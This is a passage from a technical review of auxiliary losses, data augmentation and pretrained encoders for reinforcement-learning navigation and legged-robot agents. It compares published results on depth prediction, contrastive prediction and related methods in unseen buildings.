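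Li and colleagues conclude that self-supervised losses bring no meaningful improvement over well-chosen augmentation. Their results support a slightly weaker conclusion, because the agents with one added loss all trained with the 100-pixel crop, while the standard versions of RAD and DrQ did not. When they gave DrQ that crop, its score fell to 3.9, about the same as DINO's. Adding reward prediction to the plain crop raised its score from 1.0 to 3.8, so some losses do help when the augmentation is mediocre. They didn't test DrQ's own augmentation with one loss added, so the experiments don't show whether a loss also helps when the augmentation is good.

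Good augmentation is also hard to choose. Shrinking the original image from 100 to 88 pixels raised the plain agent's score from 172 to 355 on the cheetah task but cut it from 422 to 192 on a walking task.

The ranking changed again outside these six tasks. On seven Atari games, augmentation lowered a standard agent's relative score from 2.1 to −2.2. Adding image reconstruction to an augmented agent produced the best score, 4.8. On a physical robot arm reaching for a cube, agents learned nothing useful without augmentation, and the plain random crop beat DrQ, CURL and the combination found by the first search.

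This evidence comes from tasks very unlike navigation. In the six control tasks, the camera shows the moving body, and the agent needs only its last three frames and no long-term memory. Training and testing use the same task, so the scores measure data efficiency rather than generalisation. None of the losses predicts depth. Random shifts could also work less well for an agent that has to turn accurately. For a camera with a 90° field of view, a 16-pixel shift in a 100-pixel image is equivalent to turning by more than 10°, and 10° is one full turning action for the PointGoal agents.

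The study is still a good reason to use a stronger baseline in navigation experiments. The 2016 maze papers compared their losses with plain A3C agents but not with agents trained on augmented images, so augmentation might have provided some of the same benefit more simply.

### Pretrained visual encoders

In pretraining, researchers train a visual encoder on a large set of images before using its features in a navigation agent. They can then freeze the encoder, so that reward trains only the layers above it, or fine-tune it by continuing to train it with the agent. If the encoder is frozen, an auxiliary loss can still train the agent's memory but can no longer improve the visual features.

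In *Mid-Level Visual Representations Improve Generalization and Sample Efficiency for Learning Visuomotor Policies* (2018), Sax, Emi and colleagues made an early and thorough test of frozen encoders. They used 20 networks, each trained on 4 million indoor images to solve one standard vision problem, such as estimating distance, finding edges or classifying objects. In Gibson buildings, they then trained PPO policies on each network's features for three tasks: finding a wooden crate, exploring, and reaching given coordinates while avoiding obstacles.

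All tests took place in unseen buildings, and the baselines included a "blind" agent that always received the same image. Agents that learned vision from scratch did well in training but rarely beat the blind agent in the test buildings, apparently because they had memorised the training space. Agents with the best pretrained features learned faster, reached higher final test scores and had a much smaller gap between training and test performance. The researchers had tuned the training settings for the from-scratch agent, so the comparison did not favour the pretrained ones.

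The best features depended on the task. Features from distance estimation worked best for exploration, perhaps because an explorer has to spot doorways and open space. Features from object classification worked best for finding the crate, where distance features helped little until the agent was almost touching it. A set of four encoders, chosen to cover the range of vision problems, nearly matched or beat the best single encoder on each task. These results suggest that depth prediction may teach the wrong features when the agent has to recognise its goal.

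These results are strong evidence that pretraining can improve generalisation when the agent has few places to train in. The crate-finding agents trained in a space of only 40 square metres, which was easy to memorise. In VizDoom, a simulator based on a video game, the advantage of pretrained features disappeared once the agents learning from scratch trained with random wall textures like those in the test. Sax and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning may not need pretraining if it has unlimited, varied data.

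Randomising the training environments may not be practical for harder tasks. *Robust Policies via Mid-Level Visual Representations* (Chen, Sax and colleagues, 2020) found that policies using pretrained features handled harder problems, and larger changes between training and testing, better than policies trained in randomised environments.

Pretraining still uses losses that do not depend on reward. A frozen distance-estimation encoder learned from depth targets, as an encoder with an auxiliary depth loss does, but before the agent took its first step. Sax and colleagues did not compare pretraining with auxiliary losses, so their results favour pretrained features over learning from reward alone but do not show whether pretraining is better than an auxiliary loss.

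### How recent navigation agents train

Many recent agents start from a pretrained encoder, and some are trained without reinforcement learning. *What Matters in RL-Based Methods for Object-Goal Navigation?* (2025) describes how agents that map images directly to actions first used the DD-PPO design, then adopted encoders pretrained with self-supervised losses, and more recently replaced recurrent networks with transformers. It adds that these agents need large amounts of data and transfer poorly from simulation to physical robots.

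The table compares four agents from 2019 to 2026:

| Agent | Reinforcement learning | Pretrained encoder | Depth input | Auxiliary loss | Test that isolates the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DD-PPO colour agent (Wijmans and colleagues) | Yes | No | No | None | Not applicable |
| PoliFormer (Zeng and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, frozen | No | None | Not applicable |
| Causality-Aware Navigation (Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Generalizable Environmental Understanding for Visual Navigation*) | Yes | Yes, frozen | No | Predicting the next observation | Nearly: removes the loss together with a small layer |
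| *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026) | No | Yes | No | None in the strict sense, but extra vision-language training | Compares with training on routes alone |

Qwen-RobotNav is one of the strongest recent systems, with a 75.6% success rate at finding objects in HM3D, a newer collection of scanned buildings. It starts from Qwen3-VL, a large model already trained on images and text, and learns from 15.6 million examples. For the navigation examples, training minimises the squared error between the next eight waypoints the model predicts and those of a recorded route.

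About 15% of the training examples in the *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* contain no route and instead involve reasoning about images in words. According to the report, models trained only on routes end up only reacting with sequences of actions, and the mixed training prevents this. The extra examples act like an auxiliary loss because they preserve useful features in a shared network, but they are separate data, not a second prediction made from the agent's own experience.

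Two other recent ObjectGoal systems build on large vision-language models. *IntentNav* (2026) fine-tunes one on about 2.4 million examples of where to go next, made from 23,767 recorded human searches in 28 buildings. *FOM-Nav* (2025) uses a vision-language model to choose the next destination from a map of objects and unexplored edges, and gets its visual features from DINOv2.

Pretraining also matters for agents that do have a depth sensor. *DeRep* trained policies to imitate an expert that had a map. The robot reached its goal without a collision in 37.7% of episodes with the best frozen, pretrained depth encoder, and in none with an encoder trained from scratch alongside the policy. The low success rate even with pretraining shows that a good encoder was not enough by itself.

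### Whether auxiliary losses still help at scale

The case for scale contains two claims that are easy to confuse: that an agent with enough data doesn't need auxiliary losses, and that adding them to such an agent has no benefit.

Auxiliary losses are unnecessary for some navigation tasks, because agents have succeeded without them. An agent trained with DD-PPO did so at PointGoal navigation with a perfect position sensor, and PoliFormer did so at ObjectGoal navigation in generated houses, with the help of a pretrained encoder.

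Testing the second claim requires two agents with the same large training budget, only one of which is trained with the loss. None of the large-scale experiments described here includes that comparison. It would also be hard to learn much from it in PointGoal navigation, because the DD-PPO colour agent fails in only 0.9% of episodes. Its SPL could rise by at most 0.071, and no agent without a map could probably achieve all of that gain.

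The closest test comes from Wang and colleagues, who trained PPO agents for 100 million steps on features from CLIP, a frozen encoder that had learned to match images with captions. Their loss trains the agent to predict the features of its next observation from its current features $x_t$ and action $a_t$:

$$L = \lVert \mu(x_t, a_t) - x_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

where $\mu$ is the prediction. This loss needs no extra labels. The researchers tried it with both a recurrent network and a transformer, and report these SPL figures:

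| Task | Recurrent, no loss | Recurrent, with loss | Transformer, no loss | Transformer, with loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectGoal, RoboTHOR (simulated apartments) | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| ObjectGoal, Matterport3D | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| PointGoal, Gibson | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.93 |

The loss improved SPL in all six comparisons, and on Matterport3D it doubled the transformer agent's SPL. The auxiliary loss was therefore still useful with a pretrained encoder. One plausible reason is that CLIP was trained on separate images, which don't show how a view changes when the agent moves.

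Part of the gain is certainly faster learning. In RoboTHOR, the recurrent agent with the loss reached a 48% success rate within 15 million steps, whereas an earlier run without it took 200 million to reach 47%. The transformer agent with the loss had about the same PointGoal SPL after 100 million steps as the DD-PPO colour agent had after 2.5 billion. The test sets may differ, and only one of these two agents had a pretrained encoder, but the comparison fits the idea that auxiliary losses and pretraining can substitute for experience.

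These results don't establish what happens at the largest scale, because a run of 100 million steps is only 4% as long as the DD-PPO run, and the plain agents might have caught up later. Removing the loss also removed a small layer of the network, although a single linear layer seems unlikely to explain such large differences. The tables don't include scores for the training buildings, so they don't show whether the loss narrowed the generalisation gap.

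In Procgen, too, more varied data did not make auxiliary losses redundant. Anand and colleagues' contrastive loss still helped with unlimited training levels, but the experiment did not test very long training.

Large-scale training and auxiliary losses are also compatible. In *Scaling DRL for Decision Making*, Ma, Tang and colleagues (2025) treat auxiliary training as one of several ways to scale up reinforcement learning, alongside more data and larger networks. One of their examples is AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, which combined auxiliary training with very large-scale data collection. ObjectGoal navigation would be a better task than PointGoal for measuring what the combination adds, because even PoliFormer fails in 14.5% of its ObjectGoal episodes.

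## Does depth prediction help in buildings the agent has never seen?

The original evidence for depth prediction came from mazes with the same wall layouts the agents had trained in. In 2021, Desai and Lee trained agents with and without the loss in photorealistic scans of houses, then tested them in houses they had not trained in. Both groups had the same inputs, reward and navigation network, so this comparison isolates the effect of the loss better than the maze comparison, in which the two agents trained on differently scaled rewards.

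### A coarse depth grid

The target starts as a 256 × 256 depth image from the simulator, with values between 0 and 1. Desai and Lee keep the central 128 × 128 pixels, average each 32 × 32 block, and sort the 16 results into eight bands. They use the same cut points as the 2016 code, but that code first raised each value to the tenth power, which gave distant surfaces most of the bands. Desai and Lee skip that step, so the narrowest band covers the closest surfaces, and the agent has to distinguish a wall it is about to hit from one slightly further away.

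They also changed the input to the depth head. The encoder first produces a map of features, a 28 × 28 grid with 32 numbers per cell, and then compresses it into a single vector of 512 numbers. That vector no longer keeps the features in their places in the image. The new head takes the map $O_t$ itself and attaches a copy of the recurrent state $h_t$ to every cell:

$$\hat D_t = f_d([O_t, h_t])$$

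Here $\hat D_t$ is the predicted depth grid, and the loss is the same cross-entropy as in 2016, but over 16 cells. The recurrent state lets the head use earlier views, which help it estimate distance because near surfaces shift more than far ones as the agent moves. The loss trains both the encoder and the memory.

Desai and Lee compared this with two other losses. Their inverse-dynamics head predicts the agent's action from the image before the action and the goal's relative coordinates before and after it. Their remaining-path head predicts the walkable distance to the goal from the image and the goal's coordinates, with a squared-error loss. Neither head uses the recurrent state. If the remaining-path head did, it could estimate the distance from how long the agent had been walking, without using the image.

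The inverse-dynamics problem may require less vision than it seems to, because the goal's coordinates alone are almost always enough to identify the action. A 15° turn rotates the goal's direction by 15° and leaves its distance unchanged, while a step forward normally changes the distance. Walkable distance depends much more on the scene. In one pair of examples, the goal was about 6.5 m away in a straight line in both views, but the head predicted a walk of 10.2 m from a dead end and 7.6 m from an open area.

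### Scores in held-out houses

Desai and Lee trained each main agent three times, for 25 million steps. These are the results for colour agents in unseen Gibson houses:

| Added loss | SPL, 5 million steps | SPL, 15 million | SPL, 25 million | Success, 25 million | Collisions per episode, 25 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.178 | 0.442 | 0.443 | 78.0% | 67.0 |
| Depth prediction | 0.356 | 0.638 | 0.747 | 86.8% | 34.9 |
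| Inverse dynamics | 0.370 | 0.553 | 0.655 | 81.0% | 49.5 |
| Remaining path length | 0.385 | 0.527 | 0.669 | 85.6% | 43.9 |
| All three | 0.408 | 0.688 | 0.751 | 85.6% | not given |

Depth prediction raised SPL by 0.304 at 25 million steps. The 95% confidence intervals are only about ±0.02, so the gain is very unlikely to be due to chance. The other two losses helped slightly more at first, but by 10 million steps depth prediction was helping more than either.

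Most of the improvement came from shorter routes. Dividing SPL by the success rate gives the average path efficiency of successful episodes, which was 0.57 for the plain agent and 0.86 for the depth agent. If the plain agent had matched the depth agent's success rate but kept its own efficiency, its SPL would have risen only to about 0.49.

The depth agent's routes may have been shorter because it collided less. Desai and Lee suspected that predicting depth would help the agent detect whether a step forward would hit something. After 25 million steps, the depth agent collided about half as often as the plain one. It also collided less when the two agents were about equally successful. After 10 million steps, it had 38.0 collisions per episode and a success rate of 74.8%. An agent in this simulator can sometimes shorten its route by sliding along a wall, but the plain agent had more collisions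 and longer routes, so many of its collisions were probably mistakes.

Adding more auxiliary losses to depth prediction improved final performance little. Using all three losses sped up learning midway through training, but the final SPL was level with that of depth prediction alone. Combining depth with remaining path length gave an SPL of 0.689, lower than depth alone. Desai and Lee suggest that the two losses compete for the same features, and that changing the loss weights during training might help.

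The depth loss also helped agents that already had a depth sensor, but it raised their SPL by only 0.083. That gain is smaller than the colour agents' gain, as expected if the loss mainly trains agents to extract geometry from colour. However, the sensor agents also started with a higher SPL and had less room to improve. Predicting the remaining path length helped them more, giving an SPL of 0.830 compared with 0.788 for depth prediction. This may be because agents that can already measure distances to walls still need to learn which spaces lead to the goal.

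Desai and Lee also compare their colour agent with the agent from *Habitat* that received both colour and depth. That agent had an SPL of about 0.70 after 75 million steps, less than the depth-loss agent achieved in 25 million. They did not train a colour-and-depth agent, so the comparison uses results from two papers.

### The 2016 losses in the same houses

Desai and Lee then tried two earlier losses on the same colour agent:

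| Added loss | SPL, 5 million steps | SPL, 15 million | SPL, 25 million | Success, 25 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.178 | 0.442 | 0.443 | 78.0% |
| 2016 depth architecture | 0.015 | 0.513 | 0.648 | 79.4% |
| Reward regression | 0.272 | 0.420 | 0.511 | 80.3% |
| New depth head | 0.356 | 0.638 | 0.747 | 86.8% |

With the 2016 depth architecture, the agent barely learned at first, but by 15 million steps it had overtaken the plain agent. Stopping the experiment at 10 million steps would have made depth prediction look harmful. The benefit of a depth loss depends on the design of its head as well as its target.

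This may not be a fair test of the 2016 design. Desai and Lee describe that design as predicting depth for every pixel from the encoder's compressed features. Mirowski and colleagues predicted depth on a coarse grid of 64 cells, and their most successful head took its input from the LSTM. If the reimplementation followed Desai and Lee's description, its prediction task was harder and its head was in the less successful position.

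Desai and Lee's reward regression also only partly tests the reward prediction in UNREAL. Their head estimates the immediate reward from one image and the goal's coordinates, while UNREAL uses three frames. They also don't describe a replay buffer or balanced sampling, both of which UNREAL uses.

Balanced sampling matters less here because the agent receives a reward at every step. But that reward depends on the action, with a step towards the goal earning up to 0.25 and a turn earning nothing, before a small fixed penalty. The head does not receive the action as input, so it also has to predict what the agent will do. The result is good evidence that this form of reward prediction is weaker than depth prediction in scanned houses. The experiment also leaves out pixel control, so the result does not count against UNREAL as a whole.

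### Joint training or pretraining

The depth loss might help only by giving the encoder a good start. To test this, Desai and Lee recorded images from their best agent in the training houses and trained an encoder on them without any reward. They stopped when the depth loss was about as low as it had been during joint training. They then trained a navigation agent starting with this encoder, without the depth loss.

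This agent's SPL was 0.239 after 5 million steps, ahead of the plain agent's 0.178. By 25 million steps its lead had almost disappeared (0.462 against 0.443), while the jointly trained agent had reached 0.747. Pretraining on the other two losses gave similar results, with final SPLs of 0.462 and 0.471. Most of the benefit therefore came from keeping the loss throughout training.

One plausible reason is that training on reward changed the pretrained features once the depth loss was removed. Desai and Lee let the encoder keep learning, so their experiment does not test frozen encoders, which Sax and colleagues found very useful. A frozen depth encoder might have done much better.

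*End-to-End Image-Goal Navigation for Agile Quadrotors via Recurrent State Distillation* (2026) describes a task in which pretraining was essential but not sufficient. The drone first learned to predict geometry and motion, then imitated another policy, and finally trained by reinforcement learning, which raised its success rate from 64.8% to 82.3%. Without the visual pretraining, the imitation stage never got past the first level of difficulty. Reinforcement learning that started from the pretrained encoder but skipped imitation also got stuck there.

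### Faster learning or a smaller gap

Depth prediction improved performance in unseen houses within a budget of 25 million steps. Neither Desai and Lee's paper nor their supplement gives SPL for the training houses, so we can't tell whether depth prediction narrowed the generalisation gap. The supplement plots the auxiliary losses during training, but it plots navigation scores only for the validation houses.

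The published numbers are consistent with two explanations. The plain agent might score about 0.45 in its training houses too, which would mean it has not yet learned to navigate well. Or it might score 0.75 there but fail to generalise to new houses, in which case the depth loss has closed most of a 0.30 gap.

Between 15 and 25 million steps, the plain agent's success rate in unseen houses rose from 69.9% to 78.0%, while its SPL stayed at 0.44 to 0.45. Its collisions increased from 54.9 to 67.0 per episode. It seems to have become better at reaching the goal, but not at taking a direct route. Because SPL stayed flat while the agent was still learning something that worked in new houses, the results don't settle whether it was overfitting.

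Longer runs of similar agents don't settle the question either. Desai and Lee give a score of about 0.57 for the *Habitat* colour agent after 75 million steps, which would mean the plain agent had more to learn. The results table in *Habitat* gives 0.46, possibly for a different set of unseen buildings, which would suggest the plain agent had nearly stopped improving. DD-PPO showed that colour agents without an auxiliary loss can eventually score far higher than either figure, using a larger network, more buildings and a hundred times as many steps. Desai and Lee lacked the computing power to test whether the depth loss would still help after such a long run.

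### Training the encoder without reward

An encoder that learns from reward can pick up features that earn reward only in the training buildings. Gordon, Kadian and colleagues (2019), in *SplitNet*, tried to prevent this by blocking the reward gradient before it reached the encoder. In the notation used earlier, the encoder's update loses its reinforcement-learning term:

$$\nabla_{\theta_E} L = \sum_i \lambda_i \nabla_{\theta_E} L_i$$

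Five losses train the encoder instead. Three are for predicting depth, predicting surface normals (the directions that surfaces face) and reconstructing the colour image. The other two are for predicting the action between two views and predicting the next view's features from the current features and the action.

The depth loss sums the absolute error over pixels, $\sum_p |\hat D_p - D_p|$, which the researchers chose because it encourages sharp edges. The target is a full depth image rather than a coarse grid. The policy first learns to copy the action that most shortens the remaining route, and then trains with PPO, while the encoder stays fixed.

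Gordon and colleagues compared SplitNet with an end-to-end agent, whose encoder and policy learned together by the same two steps, without the five losses. They used two collections of scans and one of synthetic buildings, called IndoorEnv. These are the PointGoal results in unseen buildings:

| Collection | SPL, end-to-end | SPL, SplitNet | Success, end-to-end | Success, SplitNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
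| IndoorEnv | 0.393 | 0.560 | 59.3% | 70.3% |
| Matterport3D | 0.521 | 0.716 | 73.3% | 84.4% |
| Gibson | 0.606 | 0.701 | 86.9% | 85.5% |

SplitNet had a higher SPL in all three collections. In Gibson, it succeeded slightly less often but took shorter routes. The success rate was not very informative there, since a blind agent trained with PPO succeeded in 82.2% of episodes. The agents did not have to learn when to stop, so these scores are not comparable with Desai and Lee's.

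Gordon and colleagues also moved agents from one collection to another. They call this a transfer between simulators, but the same program, Habitat, rendered all the images. What changed was the appearance, construction and size of the buildings. The table gives SPL in unseen buildings from the new collection, after training with different numbers of buildings from it:

| Original collection | New collection | Buildings used from the new collection | End-to-end | SplitNet |
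|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndoorEnv | Matterport3D | 0 | 0.257 | 0.376 |
| IndoorEnv | Matterport3D | 1 | got worse | 0.447 |
| IndoorEnv | Matterport3D | 10 | 0.401 | 0.531 |
| None | Matterport3D | 61 | 0.521 | 0.716 |
| Matterport3D | Gibson | 0 | 0.609 | 0.651 |
| Matterport3D | Gibson | 1 | got worse | 0.686 |
| Matterport3D | Gibson | 10 | 0.667 | 0.727 |
| None | Gibson | 72 | 0.606 | 0.701 |

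SplitNet scored higher than the end-to-end agent at every stage, but its score fell more when it moved to a new collection of buildings. In Matterport3D buildings, SplitNet's SPL was 0.340 lower when it had trained only in IndoorEnv than when it had trained in Matterport3D, compared with a difference of 0.264 for the end-to-end agent. In Gibson, SplitNet's SPL was 0.050 lower and the end-to-end agent's was no lower. SplitNet's advantage in the new collection came mostly from already being the better navigator before the move.

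SplitNet's clearest advantage was in adapting to a new collection of buildings. With ten Matterport3D buildings, it slightly outperformed an end-to-end agent trained on all 61. To adapt it, Gordon and colleagues updated the encoder and kept the policy's weights fixed. When they updated both with the same ten buildings, SPL was 0.400 instead of 0.531, apparently because the policy overfitted. This adaptation still needs depth and surface-normal targets from the new buildings.

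The same encoder also helped with new tasks. After PointGoal training in IndoorEnv, the researchers kept the encoder fixed and trained new policies to explore a building or to get as far as possible from the starting point. SplitNet overtook the other agents almost immediately on both tasks. The others learned simple behaviours, such as moving forward repeatedly and then turning. SplitNet learned to turn just before reaching a wall and to flee down long, empty hallways.

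None of these experiments isolates depth prediction. Gordon and colleagues found that the depth and surface-normal losses mattered most in their initial experiments, but they left a full ablation (removing each loss in turn) to future work. The ablation they ran tested which layers to update after a move. They also had no end-to-end agent with the same five losses, so the benefit of the losses can't be separated from the benefit of blocking the reward gradient.

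Desai and Lee's results provide part of that missing comparison. The depth loss helped their agents a great deal while reward was still training the encoder, so depth prediction can work without blocking the reward gradient, although blocking it might help further.

### From simulated houses to a real office

In *Vision-based Navigation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kulhánek, Derner and colleagues (2019) added depth prediction and two segmentation losses to UNREAL's reward prediction and pixel control. The segmentation losses train the network to label the objects in the current view and in an image of the target. The agent had to find a type of room, such as a bedroom, in 16 synthetic houses. With the three additional losses, it needed about 3 million frames of training to bring its average episode down to 200 steps, compared with about 8 million for an agent with only the UNREAL losses.

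This is evidence of faster learning in familiar houses. Kulhánek and colleagues did not test the agent in new houses or remove the losses one at a time, and they named both as future work. They also pretrained their network on about 20,000 images for this experiment. If the UNREAL agent was not pretrained in the same way, some of the speed-up came from pretraining.

On a real robot, the segmentation losses require someone to label the images by hand. In a follow-up, *Visual Navigation in Real-World Indoor Environments Using End-to-End Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Kulhánek, Derner and Babuška replaced them with losses for reconstructing the current and target images. They kept the depth loss because the robot's camera could record depth during data collection. Once trained, the robot needed only colour images.

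The agent first trained in generated office rooms. In 100 of these rooms, it found the target in all 1,000 trials, with routes averaging 41.6 steps. UNREAL, without depth prediction or image reconstruction, succeeded 99.9% of the time, and its successful routes averaged 45.5 steps. An agent with no auxiliary losses succeeded only 42.0% of the time. Because UNREAL almost always succeeded with its own auxiliary losses, depth prediction had little left to improve.

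The researchers then photographed a real office from points 0.2 m apart and trained the agents further on those images. In 1,000 simulated trials with the photographs, the agent with depth and reconstruction losses succeeded 93.6% of the time, the agent with no auxiliary losses 92.2%, and UNREAL 86.3%. Kulhánek and colleagues suspect that pixel control added noise, because the views before and after each 90° turn did not overlap. Training first in the generated rooms raised success rates by 3 to 6 percentage points, more than the full set of losses did.

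A TurtleBot 2 robot running the depth and reconstruction agent reached its target in 26 of 30 runs (86.7%), where success meant stopping within 0.3 m of the right place and facing within 30° of the right direction. The runs took place in the same office that had supplied the photographs, so they tested new starts and goals in a known layout. No other agent ran on the robot. The result shows that a policy trained with a depth loss can run on a real robot with a colour camera, but not that the loss helps in a new building.

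### Legged robots and drones

*GaussGym* includes one of the clearest recent tests of a geometry loss trained jointly with a reinforcement-learning policy. Its legged robots had to reach a goal over rough ground using colour images. A head attached to the recurrent network predicted a 3D grid of occupied space and the height of the terrain, which goes further than depth because it includes surfaces the camera can't currently see. *GaussGym* gives these scores, where 100 is the maximum, for a four-legged robot (A1) and a humanoid (T1):

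| Terrain | No camera, A1 / T1 | Camera without geometry loss, A1 / T1 | Camera with geometry loss, A1 / T1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 98.1 / 97.2 | 100.0 / 98.3 | 100.0 / 100.0 |
| Steep | 89.4 / 87.6 | 91.9 / 87.0 | 99.3 / 97.1 |
| Short stairs | 80.8 / 72.3 | 85.2 / 82.7 | 98.7 / 97.4 |
| Tall stairs | 74.0 / 60.5 | 80.8 / 76.3 | 94.4 / 92.5 |

On steep ground, the camera barely helped without the geometry loss. On tall stairs, removing the loss lowered the scores to 80.8 and 76.3, and training on half the scenes lowered them about as much, to 83.9 and 75.2. The geometry loss helped even though the policy already had features from DINOv2, a pretrained encoder.

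The researchers reported scores without error bars and did not evaluate their walking policy on unseen staircases. They transferred a stair-climbing policy to a physical robot without further training, but the robot placed its feet less precisely than in simulation. The results strongly support using geometry losses in simulated locomotion, but are weak evidence that these losses improve generalisation.

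*GeoLoco* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a similar loss to train a humanoid with a single colour camera. One head reconstructs 99 terrain heights in front of the robot, and another estimates its velocity. The policy trained only in simulation, then guided a physical Unitree G1 over difficult terrain. But its frozen encoder came from Depth Anything V2, a network already trained to estimate depth, and the training images had randomised lighting and textures. We therefore can't tell from the successful transfer alone how much the terrain loss contributed.

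An auxiliary loss for reconstructing terrain can help even a robot without a camera. *SleepWalking* (2026) trained a legged robot with PPO to reconstruct the terrain and its own physical state from body sensors. Removing both losses worsened the training curves more than removing either one alone. Joint angles depend on the ground underfoot, so predicting the robot's state may also teach the network about terrain. The curves come from training, though, so they don't show whether the losses help on new terrain.

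*DeRep* compares different geometry targets and, unusually, gives scores for both familiar and unfamiliar conditions. Its drone receives depth images. The researchers pretrained most of the encoders on Gibson scans, froze them, and trained policies on top with PPO. One encoder learned to reconstruct the depth image. Another learned reachability, which means predicting an overhead map of the places the drone could get to and the number of steps to each. A third learned both. These are average success rates over three training runs:

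| Encoder training | Familiar obstacle shapes | Tilted obstacles | Concave obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch with the policy | 33.5% | 21.0% | 0.0% |
| Depth reconstruction | 67.3% | 59.3% | 31.2% |
| Reachability | 68.7% | 63.3% | 56.2% |
| Both | 84.0% | 77.3% | 52.5% |

Depth reconstruction and reachability did equally well with familiar shapes, but among concave obstacles, such as L- and U-shaped walls, the success rate fell by 36.1 points with depth reconstruction and only 12.5 with reachability. This is evidence that reachability has a smaller generalisation gap, although the results for concave obstacles varied by about 15 points between runs.

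A drone facing a U-shaped wall needs to recognise that the open space ahead is a dead end, which depth reconstruction does not directly teach. Similarly, predicting the remaining path helped Desai and Lee's depth-sensor agents more than predicting depth did. For an agent that already receives depth, targets that describe where it can go may be more useful than depth values. However, these encoders were all trained before the policy, so the comparison does not test an auxiliary loss trained jointly with the policy.

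Depth losses are now also used in robot policies trained by imitation. *GenPA* (2026) adds a depth head with a weight of 0.1 and removes it after training. *What Limits Vision-and-Language Navigation?* (2026) trains a model that follows written instructions to predict its next actions and the scene's depth. *MonoDream* (2025) trains the same kind of model to predict features of current and future colour and depth panoramas. The model performed worst without its auxiliary tasks. Sparse reward is not a problem for any of these policies, because each training example already contains the right action.

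Auxiliary losses that don't predict depth can also produce large gains in unseen buildings. *SIGN* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained a drone policy to find the place shown in a photograph. Auxiliary losses trained the policy to predict the reward, the next view's features and the end of the episode, and a further loss kept it stable when the image shifted slightly. In unseen Gibson houses, its SPL was 0.533, compared with 0.350 for a similar agent trained for the same number of steps. Both were trained only in Gibson, and the *SIGN* policy also scored higher in Matterport3D (0.350 compared with 0.229) and HM3D (0.309 compared with 0.201). These losses needed no depth labels, although the drone separately used a depth camera to avoid collisions.

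## Can losses that need no depth labels do as well?

Depth targets take almost no effort to get in a simulator, but a physical robot needs a depth sensor to collect them. Self-supervised losses don't require one.

In Desai and Lee's experiments, inverse dynamics and reward regression both did worse than depth prediction. But these are only two of the available self-supervised losses, and probably not the best.

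### Three losses from the agent's own experience

In their 2020 PointGoal navigation experiments, Ye and colleagues chose three losses meant to teach the agent how its actions change what it sees. All three use the stretches of $T = 128$ steps that PPO already collects. As before, $z_t$ is the encoder's features and $h_t$ is the recurrent state.

The inverse dynamics head predicts the action $a_t$ from $z_t$, $z_{t+1}$ and $h_T$, the recurrent state at the end of the stretch. Including $h_T$ encourages the recurrent state to retain the agent's past actions. Unlike Desai and Lee's version, this head does not receive the goal's coordinates before and after the action, so it can't infer a turn from the change in the goal's direction.

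**Temporal distance.** The head receives the features of two random images from the stretch, together with $h_T$, and predicts how many steps apart they were, as a fraction of $T$. If the images are 32 steps apart, the target is 0.25. Two nearly identical views might come from consecutive steps or from separate visits to the same corridor, and the head needs the agent's memory to distinguish the two cases. The task therefore resembles loop-closure prediction, but doesn't require the agent's position.

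**Contrastive prediction (CPC|A).** The head has to recognise the true future view among false ones, given the actions in between. A second GRU starts from the agent's recurrent state and receives only the next $k$ actions:

$$g_0 = h_t, \qquad g_i = \text{GRU}(a_{t+i-1}, \, g_{i-1})$$

A small classifier $c$ then outputs the probability that a set of features belongs to the image the agent really saw $i$ steps later. With $z^-$ as the features of an image from another moment or another trajectory, the loss is

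$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} \Big[ \log c(g_i, z_{t+i}) + \log\big(1 - c(g_i, z^-)\big) \Big]$$

Suppose an agent in a corridor has a doorway to its left, and its next four actions are three left turns and a step forward. The second GRU receives the first "turn left" and produces $g_1$. The classifier uses $g_1$ and an image's features to estimate the probability that the image is the true next one. It outputs 0.8 for the true next image and 0.3 for an image of a kitchen from another trajectory. The loss for this step is $-\log 0.8 - \log 0.7 \approx 0.58$, compared with about 1.39 for a classifier that always outputs 0.5.

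The same happens after each of the other three actions, and the second GRU never receives the images in between. By the fourth step the agent is facing the doorway, so the head can do well only if $h_t$ already contained information about what lay to the left.

Ye and colleagues tried values of $k$ from 1 to 16. Sixteen turns of 10° add up to 160°, and sixteen forward steps to 4 m, so at $k = 16$ the task often involves places outside the current view. A possible weakness is that some false images are easy to reject. If the kitchen is in a different house, the agent may be able to reject it by its colours without knowing the layout.

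### Results in 14 held-out houses

Ye and colleagues gave the DD-PPO agent a colour camera, a ResNet18 encoder (a standard convolutional network) and one GRU. They trained each version in 72 Gibson houses for 40 million steps, which took about a week on one GPU, and repeated this with four random seeds. These are the best average scores in the 14 held-out houses:

| Added loss | SPL | Success | AUC (SPL) |
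|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.545 | 71.4% | 0.422 |
| Temporal distance | 0.564 | 75.6% | 0.441 |
| Inverse dynamics | 0.588 | 79.8% | 0.458 |
| Contrastive, 1 step | 0.628 | 79.6% | 0.480 |
| Contrastive, 4 steps | 0.658 | 81.5% | 0.512 |
| Contrastive, 16 steps | 0.663 | 81.9% | 0.514 |
| Contrastive, all five horizons | 0.687 | 83.1% | 0.523 |
| All seven losses, one recurrent network | 0.696 | 84.2% | 0.532 |
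| All seven losses, separate networks with attention | 0.707 | 85.4% | 0.594 |

Every loss helped, although the gain from temporal distance was about as large as the error margins. Contrastive prediction helped most. Predicting four steps ahead worked better than predicting one, but going beyond four made little difference.

Inverse dynamics raised the success rate as much as one-step contrastive prediction did, but its SPL was 0.04 lower. Ye and colleagues observe that agents trained with inverse dynamics or temporal distance wander more, though they reach the goal more often than the plain agent.

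For the first 4 or 5 million steps, agents with an auxiliary loss did slightly worse than the plain agent, and those with several losses on one recurrent network did clearly worse. Ye and colleagues suggest that the extra losses distract the agent from its first few successes, before it has learned that reaching the goal earns reward. An untrained agent also often chooses "stop" after a few steps, which leaves stretches of experience too short for two of the losses, contrastive prediction and temporal distance.

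This counts against the usual argument that auxiliary losses are most useful while reward is still scarce. It might make sense to start with a low auxiliary-loss weight and raise it later. *EnvRL* (2026), which trains language-model agents with state prediction and inverse dynamics, instead lets the weights of both losses decay during training.

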